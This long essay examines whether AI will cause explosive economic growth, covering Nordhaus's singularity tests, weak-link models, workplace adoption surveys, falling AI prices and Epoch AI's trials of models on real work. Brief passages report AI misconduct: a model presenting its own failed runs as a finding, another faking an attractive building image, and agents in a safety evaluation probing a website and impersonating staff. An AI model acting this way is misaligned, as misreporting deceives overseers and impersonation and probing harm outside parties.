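Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 20 of whom do paperwork, and an invention makes the paperwork instantaneous. The other work takes as long as before and nothing can replace it. The 20 clerks join the other 80 workers, so 100 people now do the work that 80 did before, and output rises by a quarter. No later improvement in paperwork can add anything, because it already takes no time. Halving the time spent on paperwork would have freed ten clerks and raised output by about 11 per cent.

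If a share s of all work becomes instantaneous, output rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). To make output ten times as large, inventors would have to eliminate 90 per cent of the work. The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If paperwork becomes instantaneous but clerks cannot do other jobs, and the economy already had all the paperwork it needed, output does not rise at all.

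### When people can replace the slow goods

The answer changes if people can use the fast-improving good in place of the others. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they make that switch. If information becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to handicrafts, and people respond by using σ per cent more of it relative to handicrafts, the elasticity is σ. Their relative spending on information then changes by about (σ − 1) per cent, so it falls when σ is below 1 and rises when σ is above 1.

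The table shows what happens to an economy that spends 10 per cent of its money on information as the relative price of information falls a thousandfold. The last column assumes that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year in information and 1 per cent a year in everything else.

| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share of spending after the fall | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
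| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% a year |
| 1 | 10% | 3.9% a year |
| 1.25 | 38% | 12% a year |
| 2 | 99% | 30% a year |

With an elasticity of 0.5, information gets so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, and further progress there barely raises overall growth. The economist William Baumol described this slowdown, known as the cost disease, in which spending shifts towards the work that improves least, such as nursing or live music. With an elasticity of 2, information comes to account for nearly all spending, but growth still cannot exceed 30 per cent a year, the rate at which information improves. Growth can rise without limit only if information also helps produce more information.

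### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model in which this can happen. Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. In the model, people make a single product from labour, which grows slowly, and "information capital", which improves quickly. The product can be consumed or turned into more capital. If α is capital's share of income, then

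growth of output = α × (growth of capital + rate at which capital improves) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

When the elasticity between capital and labour is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. When it is above 1, α rises towards 1, and the economy eventually uses information capital to make more information capital. A constant share of output goes into new capital, and each unit of capital produces more every year. If capital improves by 10 per cent a year, the capital stock's growth rate therefore rises by about 10 per cent a year.

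This makes output a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computers, so it is finite on every date even though its growth rate has no ceiling. Nordhaus put the singularity at the point where growth passes 20 per cent a year, which would double output in less than four years. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 per cent a year, although workers received a vanishing share of total income.

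He then looked for signs of this process in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Unclear, because estimates are close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | 1890–2014 | No. Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | 1948–2015 | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
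| Capital growing ever faster than output | Since 1960 | No. Capital fell slowly relative to output |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Yes, but slowly |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | To 2014 | No broad gains |

In the simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share in the United States would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

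Consumer spending does not suggest an approaching singularity either. Among 89 categories of spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telephones, video, internet services and similar products were an exception, because their share rose as their prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent pattern within that group.

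These data predate modern AI systems. In more recent figures from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, slightly slower than the trend Nordhaus extended, and at that rate the share would reach 80 per cent in about 2120. Jones also wrote in 2026 that no innovation of the past 150 years seemed to have changed the long-run growth rate. But two or three fast years would barely change a 150-year average, so that average cannot rule out an upturn that began in 2025.

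### A threshold nobody has crossed

The main objection to these tests is that they look for a gradual approach to something that might arrive abruptly. Nordhaus himself notes that reducing an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Records from decades of shrinking crews would not show what happens at zero. Estimates of the elasticity have the same weakness, because they come from a period when computers helped people with most jobs but could not do the whole job. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

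Jones and Tonetti's own simulations strengthen the objection. The simulations compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and falls back to about half a per cent a year in the second. If machines improve at their historical pace, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

But if growth can look normal until a sudden break, that fact could be used to defend any forecast of a break, however unlikely. It makes past data weak evidence against a singularity, but gives no reason to expect one. An indicator that moves early would help, but the capital share is a doubtful candidate. It rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when the tasks they already do get cheaper. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios these effects cancel out, and growth explodes while the share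 stays near 37 per cent. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a different economy, where machines improve as they collect data, and finds that the share can keep rising even when tasks cannot easily replace one another. A flat capital share therefore does not rule out explosive growth, and a rising one does not show that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1.

### Weak links

Jones calls the slow, irreplaceable parts of production "weak links". The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold. Making every other part of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it.

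Jones and Tonetti describe the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Machines and people can replace each other within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. If the output of the other tasks stays the same, making tasks worth a share s of the economy infinitely productive multiplies total output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

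Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third of the economy, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by about 19 per cent.

The 19 per cent gain is surprisingly small partly because the calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as productive there as in their old jobs, the gain at the same elasticity would be about 78 per cent. Retrained accountants would probably not be that productive as electricians, so the actual gain should lie somewhere in between. Spread over twenty years, 19 per cent adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth and 78 per cent adds about 2.9. Either would be a large change by historical standards, but the extra growth would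 last only as long as the transition.

Lasting growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate is fragile because it depends on how quickly machines took over tasks, which they measured by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and workers improve falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

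They then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation further. In their slower scenario, machines improve as they have across private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6 per cent in 2030 and nearly 10 per cent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential work always needs people. The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the American average, so the actual economy is already behind it.

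A single number, Φ, largely determines where these paths lead. When total output rises by 1 per cent, research spending rises with it, and the new ideas eventually raise output per person by Φ per cent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth pays for a larger one, as in hyperbolic growth. If it is below 1, growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The faster scenario has a Φ of 2.06. The slower one has 0.95, which with population growing by 1 per cent a year gives 19 per cent growth in the very long run, almost the rate at which Nordhaus placed the singularity. So weak links in this theory mostly delay very fast growth, by a century or more in the slower case. But on Jones and Tonetti's shortcut formula, halving the rate of automation would reduce Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3 per cent. Their data can't really tell these futures apart.

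### The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti list a review by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) among the works that take explosive growth from AI seriously. The argument in this literature is that an economy can use its output to build more factories but not more workers, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains because there are too few people to work with them. If AI systems and robots could do every job, the economy could also use its output to add labour, and that limit would disappear.

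In Jones and Tonetti's starting figures, the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year. If machines did all the work, the stock of machines would grow by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If each machine then became twice as productive, the stock would grow by 11 per cent a year, and after another doubling of productivity, by 27 per cent. If machines improved by 10 per cent a year, the two doublings would take about 14 years.

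By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). So a company can already buy large amounts of extra labour for one kind of work. The singularity argument holds only if the same becomes true of nearly all work, including physical work.

The disagreement is mostly about how soon that could happen. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the theory, describes one model in which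 the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded, and a newer one in which fast enough automation could produce a growth singularity despite bottlenecks.

Some limits on growth would remain even after full automation. As Conversable Economist notes, AI will not create more land or natural resources. Nordhaus was less worried about energy and materials, because the power needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computer ENIAC. His point is fair for computing, but steelmaking and freight have not had efficiency gains on that scale.

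Slow growth can also come with a lot of upheaval. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the economy becomes only 19 per cent larger while machines replace every cognitive worker. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. Strengthening one link does little for a chain, but breaking one ruins it, so an attacker with powerful AI could do great harm long before AI made everyone rich. Growth figures therefore test only part of premise 3.

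### The moving bottleneck in science

Scientists are already seeing one part of their work speed up while the rest does not. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

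The weak-link theory predicts a growing backlog when ideas become easier to produce but experiments do not become easier to run. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. A quarter said their backlog had shrunk, which suggests that AI can speed up testing too. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and asked for opinions about backlogs rather than counting them.

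Saving seven hours frees about 16 per cent of a 45-hour week, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI had produced. A biologist with a predicted protein has to make it and test it in a living system, unlike a mathematician with a proof. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that fields that can test ideas entirely by computer should speed up most, though they still need computing power and good data.

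Scientists are more optimistic than these figures might suggest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents had already chosen to use ChatGPT, and reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific use of it. Discovery could well speed up in every field, but by far less than reading and writing.

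The bottleneck can move again if AI helps with the slow stages. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could match patients to clinical trials, which now takes people many hours of searching medical records. Laboratory robots could run more experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. As each stage speeds up, the remaining ones take up a larger share of the total time. Better matching would fill a drug trial sooner, but the patients would still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works.

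## How fast AI is spreading, and whether it can escape the limits

Most office work has no built-in delay like a drug trial, so if any technology can spread as fast as it is invented, AI in offices should. So far, the number of people using AI, the time it saves them and their spending on it have grown at very different rates.

### How many people and firms use AI

American surveys differ widely on how many people use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a household survey. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Bureau's separate survey of firms with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask about generative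 AI every quarter. The writer Dror Poleg tracks the newest results from that survey.

| Survey | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, households | Workers who have used AI for any of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI in their job at all | February 2026 | 50% |
| Gallup | Employees who use it at least a few times a week | February 2026 | 28% |
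| Gallup | Employees who use it daily | February 2026 | 13% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who used it for their job in the past week | Spring 2026 | nearly 40% |
| Census Bureau, firms | Firms that use AI | End of 2025 | 18% |

The share of firms using AI is so low partly because each firm counts once, whatever its size. If nine firms have five workers each, a tenth has 455, and only the largest uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use it but 91 per cent of workers have an employer that does. Owners may also not know that their employees use chatbots, or may not think of this as use by the firm.

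The figures also depend on how the questions are worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it now asks about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the 18 per cent is not comparable with earlier figures. Under the old question, the share grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. A list of 11 tasks may also remind people of uses they would forget if asked a single general question.

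The Real-Time Population Survey recruits people online, so it could overestimate AI use. But its estimate of how many people use ChatGPT closely matched the estimate from a survey that chose home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

In Gallup's first figures, from the second quarter of 2023, 21 per cent of employees used AI at work. Eleven quarters later, 50 per cent did. If AI use is following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, its slope is about 0.48 a year, and going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling would take about nine years. With a ceiling of 80 per cent, it would take about eight. The 31 household products that Van den Bulte studied also had an average slope of 0.48, so AI has been spreading through American workplaces about as fast as the average electrical appliance spread through American homes.

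AI got off to a quick start, as newer household products tended to. About half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a fifth of employees told Gallup they used AI at work, although some of them presumably meant older kinds of AI. The comparison with household products is limited, because two data points are not much to fit a curve to, and because people buy an appliance only once, whereas anyone can try a chatbot.

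### How much of the work it does

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Averaged over all workers, including those who do not use AI, the saving rose from 1.6 per cent of working hours in early 2025 to 2.2 per cent in early 2026, or a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. If about four in ten workers use AI in a given week, each user saves a little more than two hours. The U.S. Census Bureau found similar savings among people who had used AI at work in the past week. A quarter thought it had saved them less than an hour, and 31 per cent thought one to two hours.

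These are people's own guesses about work they did not have to do. The same economists also track how many working hours people spend actively using AI, but this measure is even rougher. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that people choose from broad ranges and the survey uses the midpoint. Someone who used AI for one to four hours on each of five days could have spent 5 to 20 hours on it, but the survey records 12.5.

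*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks workers use generative AI for. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers gave about 14,000 workers a list of the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20 per cent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 per cent used it in only one out of six. AI use did not exceed 70 per cent for any single task. The researchers call this "widespread but shallow" adoption.

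Adoption was highest among managers, professionals and people in computing and finance, for tasks such as writing and analysing data. It was lowest in personal services, manual work and work dealing directly with people. Predictions of which tasks AI could do explained between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation in AI use between tasks. Office clerks used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs used it more.

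Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task, and researchers have done the same with conversations from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Bick and colleagues found that the survey and these three sets of chat logs agreed poorly, with every correlation between them below 0.4. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a contract is drafting a legal document, but someone who sees only the text would probably classify it as editing. More than 15 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in occupations that employ only 2.4 per cent of workers. The logs are therefore better evidence of what people ask chatbots to do than of which jobs they are doing.

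Use of AI could still deepen a lot. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and people whose jobs included tasks that suit AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn to use AI on an obvious task and then find it easy to extend to others. If so, the limited use in 2026 is an early stage, but each worker still has to get through it.

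### Revenue and price

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the hours people spend using AI. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

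Revenue can grow tenfold while the time workers save grows by a third, because a few customers can spend enormous amounts. A software company that runs dozens of AI agents pays for each one, but its programmers count as only a handful of AI users in a survey. Anthropic also started with almost no revenue and may have won some of its customers from rivals. Revenue is therefore a good measure of how deeply the heaviest users have adopted AI, but not of how far AI has spread.

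This revenue is also still small compared with what AI companies hope to replace. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, and $100 billion is less than 0.2% of that. Three more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Amodei agrees that growth has to slow.

AI prices are falling even faster than revenue is rising. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman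 and Bye calculate that the price of computing has fallen only a sixth as fast.

Other estimates of how fast the cost falls vary. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found about 25-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is newly reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

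If price were the main obstacle, AI should be spreading much faster than it is. If AI users differed as much as the farms in David's model of reaper adoption, and the minimum size at which AI is profitable fell 13-fold a year, adoption would go from 10 to 90 per cent in about eight months. At the pace shown in Gallup's figures, it would take about nine years.

One reason is that AI was already cheap. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes for a science question, the answer costs $5. A model that charges 30 cents removes 94 per cent of that cost, so making it practically free would save only the other 6 per cent. The remaining costs are mostly people's time. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of finished work also includes failed attempts and the person who signs it off, and that this total must be falling much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors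 have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in price.

### Months or decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades because safety requirements, reorganisation and regulation slow the stages after invention. Suppose a method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a dependable product and fifteen to spread through organisations. An AI that invented the method instantly would cut the total from twenty years to eighteen.

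Amodei describes two fast exponentials, one in what the models can do and a second, lagging one in their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer can start using it almost immediately, but a large company first has to get legal approval, check security and compliance, set up accounts and persuade managers that it is worth, say, $50 million. So large companies adopt it many months after individual programmers and start-ups do.

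Amodei names nearly the same obstacles as Narayanan and Kapoor but disagrees with them about how long the obstacles will last. He expects AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years later, and would reluctantly extend that to five years.

Amodei sells the product, so he has an interest in predicting rapid adoption. But he also has to bet money on the prediction, because he must decide how much computing power to buy a year or two before he needs it. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought enough for tenfold growth and got fivefold, it would go bankrupt, so it buys less. His purchases show that he is less sure how fast AI will spread than he is about the speed of invention.

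Patel told Amodei, "I feel like diffusion is cope that people say," meaning that people blame slow diffusion when a model can't do the job. If AI could do the work, he argues, it should be easier to take on than a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. A new AI system could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy, and an employer that had vetted one copy would not have to vet the next.

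This is a strong argument, but firms know how to hire people. They can rely on contracts, references, professional licences, probation periods and centuries of law about who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. They have almost none of these for AI agents. Giving an AI system to 3,000 programmers is also a much bigger decision than hiring one person. And if every copy of an AI is the same, every copy has the same faults, which is why the mistakes of a few cars took Waymo's whole fleet off California's freeways.

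The task survey also counts against Patel's view. Workers who do the same task and have access to the same models often differ in whether they use AI, which the models' lack of ability can't easily explain. Patel could answer that the tasks only sound the same, since "prepare reports" covers both routine summaries and difficult analysis. He could also say that the non-users tried AI and found it useless, and the survey does not rule this out.

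Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for simple jobs such as finding the best clips in a transcript. He finds that the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he cannot teach them to improve as he would a new employee, so he still hires people. Amodei replied that programming tools manage without this kind of learning because they can read a company's entire code before starting work. Patel thinks programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is written down. If he is right, AI will spread quickly where work is well documented and much more slowly where the important knowledge is in people's heads.

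### Real work at a willing firm

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the price estimates, is a good place to test Patel's view, because the obstacles on Amodei's list hardly apply there. Its staff study AI and wanted to automate their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave six models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. The best two models met 65 per cent of those standards on average, and a human would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

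The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six reached the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are nearly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they rated their own work above better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

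So Patel is right about Epoch AI. It didn't use AI for these tasks because the models lacked the ability, and benchmark scores had made them look more capable than they were. His view also predicts quick adoption once models have the ability, and that happened with making basic charts, the one task Epoch AI dropped from the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

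Epoch AI is a small, keen organisation that can change how it works quickly, so its speed shows how fast AI can spread but is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a bank would adopt it. The results also partly fit the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who see what Patel calls missing ability as a slow stage between invention and use. The two sides still disagree about whether better general models will close that gap in every field at once or people will have to close it separately for each kind of work.

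Paid freelance work gives a similar result. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's on 240 real projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8 per cent. The rise took about eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the rate is probably higher now.

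Low success rates like these make AI worth very little, and then its value climbs quickly. Suppose a person does a job in time T. Someone can instead let the AI try first, spend time C checking the result, and do the whole job by hand if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

C + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if p is greater than C/T. The table shows how much time this saves.

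| AI's success rate | If checking takes 10% of the job | If checking takes 20% of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | loses 7.5% | loses 17.5% |
| 15.8% | saves 5.8% | loses 4.2% |
| 50% | saves 40% | saves 30% |
| 90% | saves 80% | saves 70% |

A customer who checks carefully would be right to ignore an AI that succeeds one time in six, and to use it almost all the time once it succeeds nine times in ten. The real change is more gradual, because people can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. Even so, if ability keeps improving, slow adoption so far is weak evidence of slow adoption later.

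The checking is hard to automate. The Decoder reports that AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high on the index. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a building, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice that it was flawed. As long as people have to do the checking, the saving can't go above 1 − C/T, however good the AI becomes.

### AI that does its own installation

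Factory owners who bought electric motors also had to pay engineers to redesign their buildings. An AI system can do part of the equivalent work itself, which no earlier general-purpose technology could. It can read the manuals for a company's old software, write the code that connects that software to the AI, and teach the staff how to use the result. If most of the complementary investment AI needs is thinking and typing, better AI also makes that investment cheaper, and diffusion could speed up along with invention.

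Amodei gave the present-day example of a company whose AI agents can't work freely until someone rewrites an old program that checks software before release. "Yes, the model can do that," he said, but someone has to tell it to, and the work takes time.

Claude Code is probably the best test so far of how much time AI can save by doing the technical work of its own adoption, because it is already almost effortless to install. Amodei says large companies still adopt it many months after start-ups do, so most of that delay must come from approvals, budgets and persuasion. If a company needs twelve months to introduce an AI system, four of them for technical work, an AI that did that work instantly would cut the wait to eight months. It could also draft the legal and security reviews, but a manager would still have to read them and take responsibility.

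An AI that installs itself also needs wide access to a company's systems, which security departments have good reason to restrict. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026, when AI agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents obtained no private data. But an employer who reads about such cases may well give agents less access, and they would then install themselves more slowly.

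So self-installation would shorten the wait without ending it, but eight months is far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei says many large companies already take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they find Claude Code so productive. If companies shorten approvals whenever the benefit is big enough, approvals do not impose the fixed delay that the diffusion objection needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would then depend on the fields where a shortcut could kill someone, and on the slower job of reorganising the work once the software is in place.

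### New firms in place of old ones

AI can spread without old firms adopting it if new firms replace them. New industries were the first to electrify their factories, and start-ups have a similar advantage with AI. A start-up that has used AI agents since its first day has no old software, job descriptions or approval process to change. Software and consulting firms also need less equipment than manufacturers, so new ones should be able to grow faster than electrified factories did.

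How soon the newcomers displace the old firms depends on how fast they gain customers. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 50 per cent a year. They will have half the market after a little more than eleven years. If the ratio doubles every year, it takes between six and seven years, and if it grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's revenue did, it takes two.

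Few markets have ever moved to new suppliers at that last rate. Anthropic is a misleading example because it was selling something new and did not have to win every sale from an existing supplier. A new bank needs a licence and depositors who trust it, and a new hospital needs a building. Customers also have their own habits, contracts and approval processes, so a start-up that adopts AI in a day may still wait a year for a large customer to sign.

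New firms would also need AI that can do the work. At the rate Claude Fable 5 reached on the Remote Labor Index, a design studio with no human designers would fail on about five out of six similar projects. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models are "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. But he stresses that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A start-up still has to compete with old firms to hire people for the other tasks.

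This route is strongest in industries whose product is digital, whose customers can switch easily and which need no licence. Software is the obvious case, and Patel used it against Amodei, asking where the renaissance of new software is if AI makes programmers so productive. He also mentioned a study of experienced developers who felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. Amodei said that nobody at Anthropic has time for tools that only feel useful. The study is from 2025 and the models have improved a great deal since, so it is better evidence of how badly people judge their own productivity than of how well the tools of late 2026 work.

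### Research that needs no customers

An AI laboratory can use its own systems without waiting for a customer or a regulator. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin there while organizations elsewhere in the economy are still conducting security reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this could prove them wrong.

Amodei said early in 2026 that AI coding tools were speeding up Anthropic's work by about 15 to 20 per cent overall, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months before. METR's later estimate was much higher, a twofold speed-up in a year, mostly due to AI. Patel doubted that the feedback loop was strong, because the company with the best tools should have pulled ahead, but the leading companies kept overtaking one another. Amodei answered that an advantage of 5 per cent was too small to notice but would now start to grow, and that rivals had also been using Anthropic's models.

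In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI to argue that progress on real research work is much slower than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's estimate. It does suggest that a gap like the one Epoch AI found also exists inside a laboratory.

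Laboratories also need customers more than this argument implies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company can borrow or raise that money for a while, but lenders and investors provide it because they expect future sales. If slow diffusion disappointed them, the laboratory would have fewer chips and so fewer AI researchers. According to the argument from accelerating change, invention speeds up diffusion, but Amodei's fear of bankruptcy is an example of diffusion limiting invention.

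A bigger problem for this route is that it produces only an invention, and better AI changes nothing outside the laboratory until people use it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by the end of the decade, although people will have strong incentives to break through the physical bottlenecks. Amodei himself pointed out that the world has had a polio vaccine for half a century and has still not eradicated polio.

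But a much more capable model would be worth much more to its users, who would probably adopt it faster, just as farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was most profitable. The laboratory route could therefore speed up the other two by giving firms a model that passes checks that current models fail and is better at installing AI. It does not escape the limits by itself, but it is the only one of the three routes that could plausibly change the size of the gains from adoption.

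### Evidence that would separate the positions

The clearest test would measure how long firms take to hand over tasks that AI can already do to a professional standard. Patel's view implies that most firms would do so within months, as Epoch AI did with its charts, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that many would still be using people years later. The survey of tasks by Bick and colleagues could supply the data on use if someone matched it with gradings like Epoch AI's for the same tasks. It would be hard for Patel to explain why only a third of workers used AI for a task two years after it first met the standard.

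Time saved is also worth tracking, because people can have an AI subscription without doing anything differently. The share of hours saved rose by about half a percentage point in the year to early 2026. If it keeps rising by that amount each year, it will reach 10 per cent in about 2040; if it instead grows by a third each year, it will do so in about 2031. Both projections fit that year's five quarterly figures reasonably well, and two more years of data should be enough to tell them apart. Amodei's view seems to require faster growth than either.

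Revenue could be a misleading measure of how widely AI is used. If annual AI revenue tripled each year from $100 billion, it would reach $2.7 trillion after three years, which only widespread and deep use could support. But revenue could also keep rising because AI companies and a few software firms buy more from one another, so the number of different industries that pay for AI matters as much as the total.

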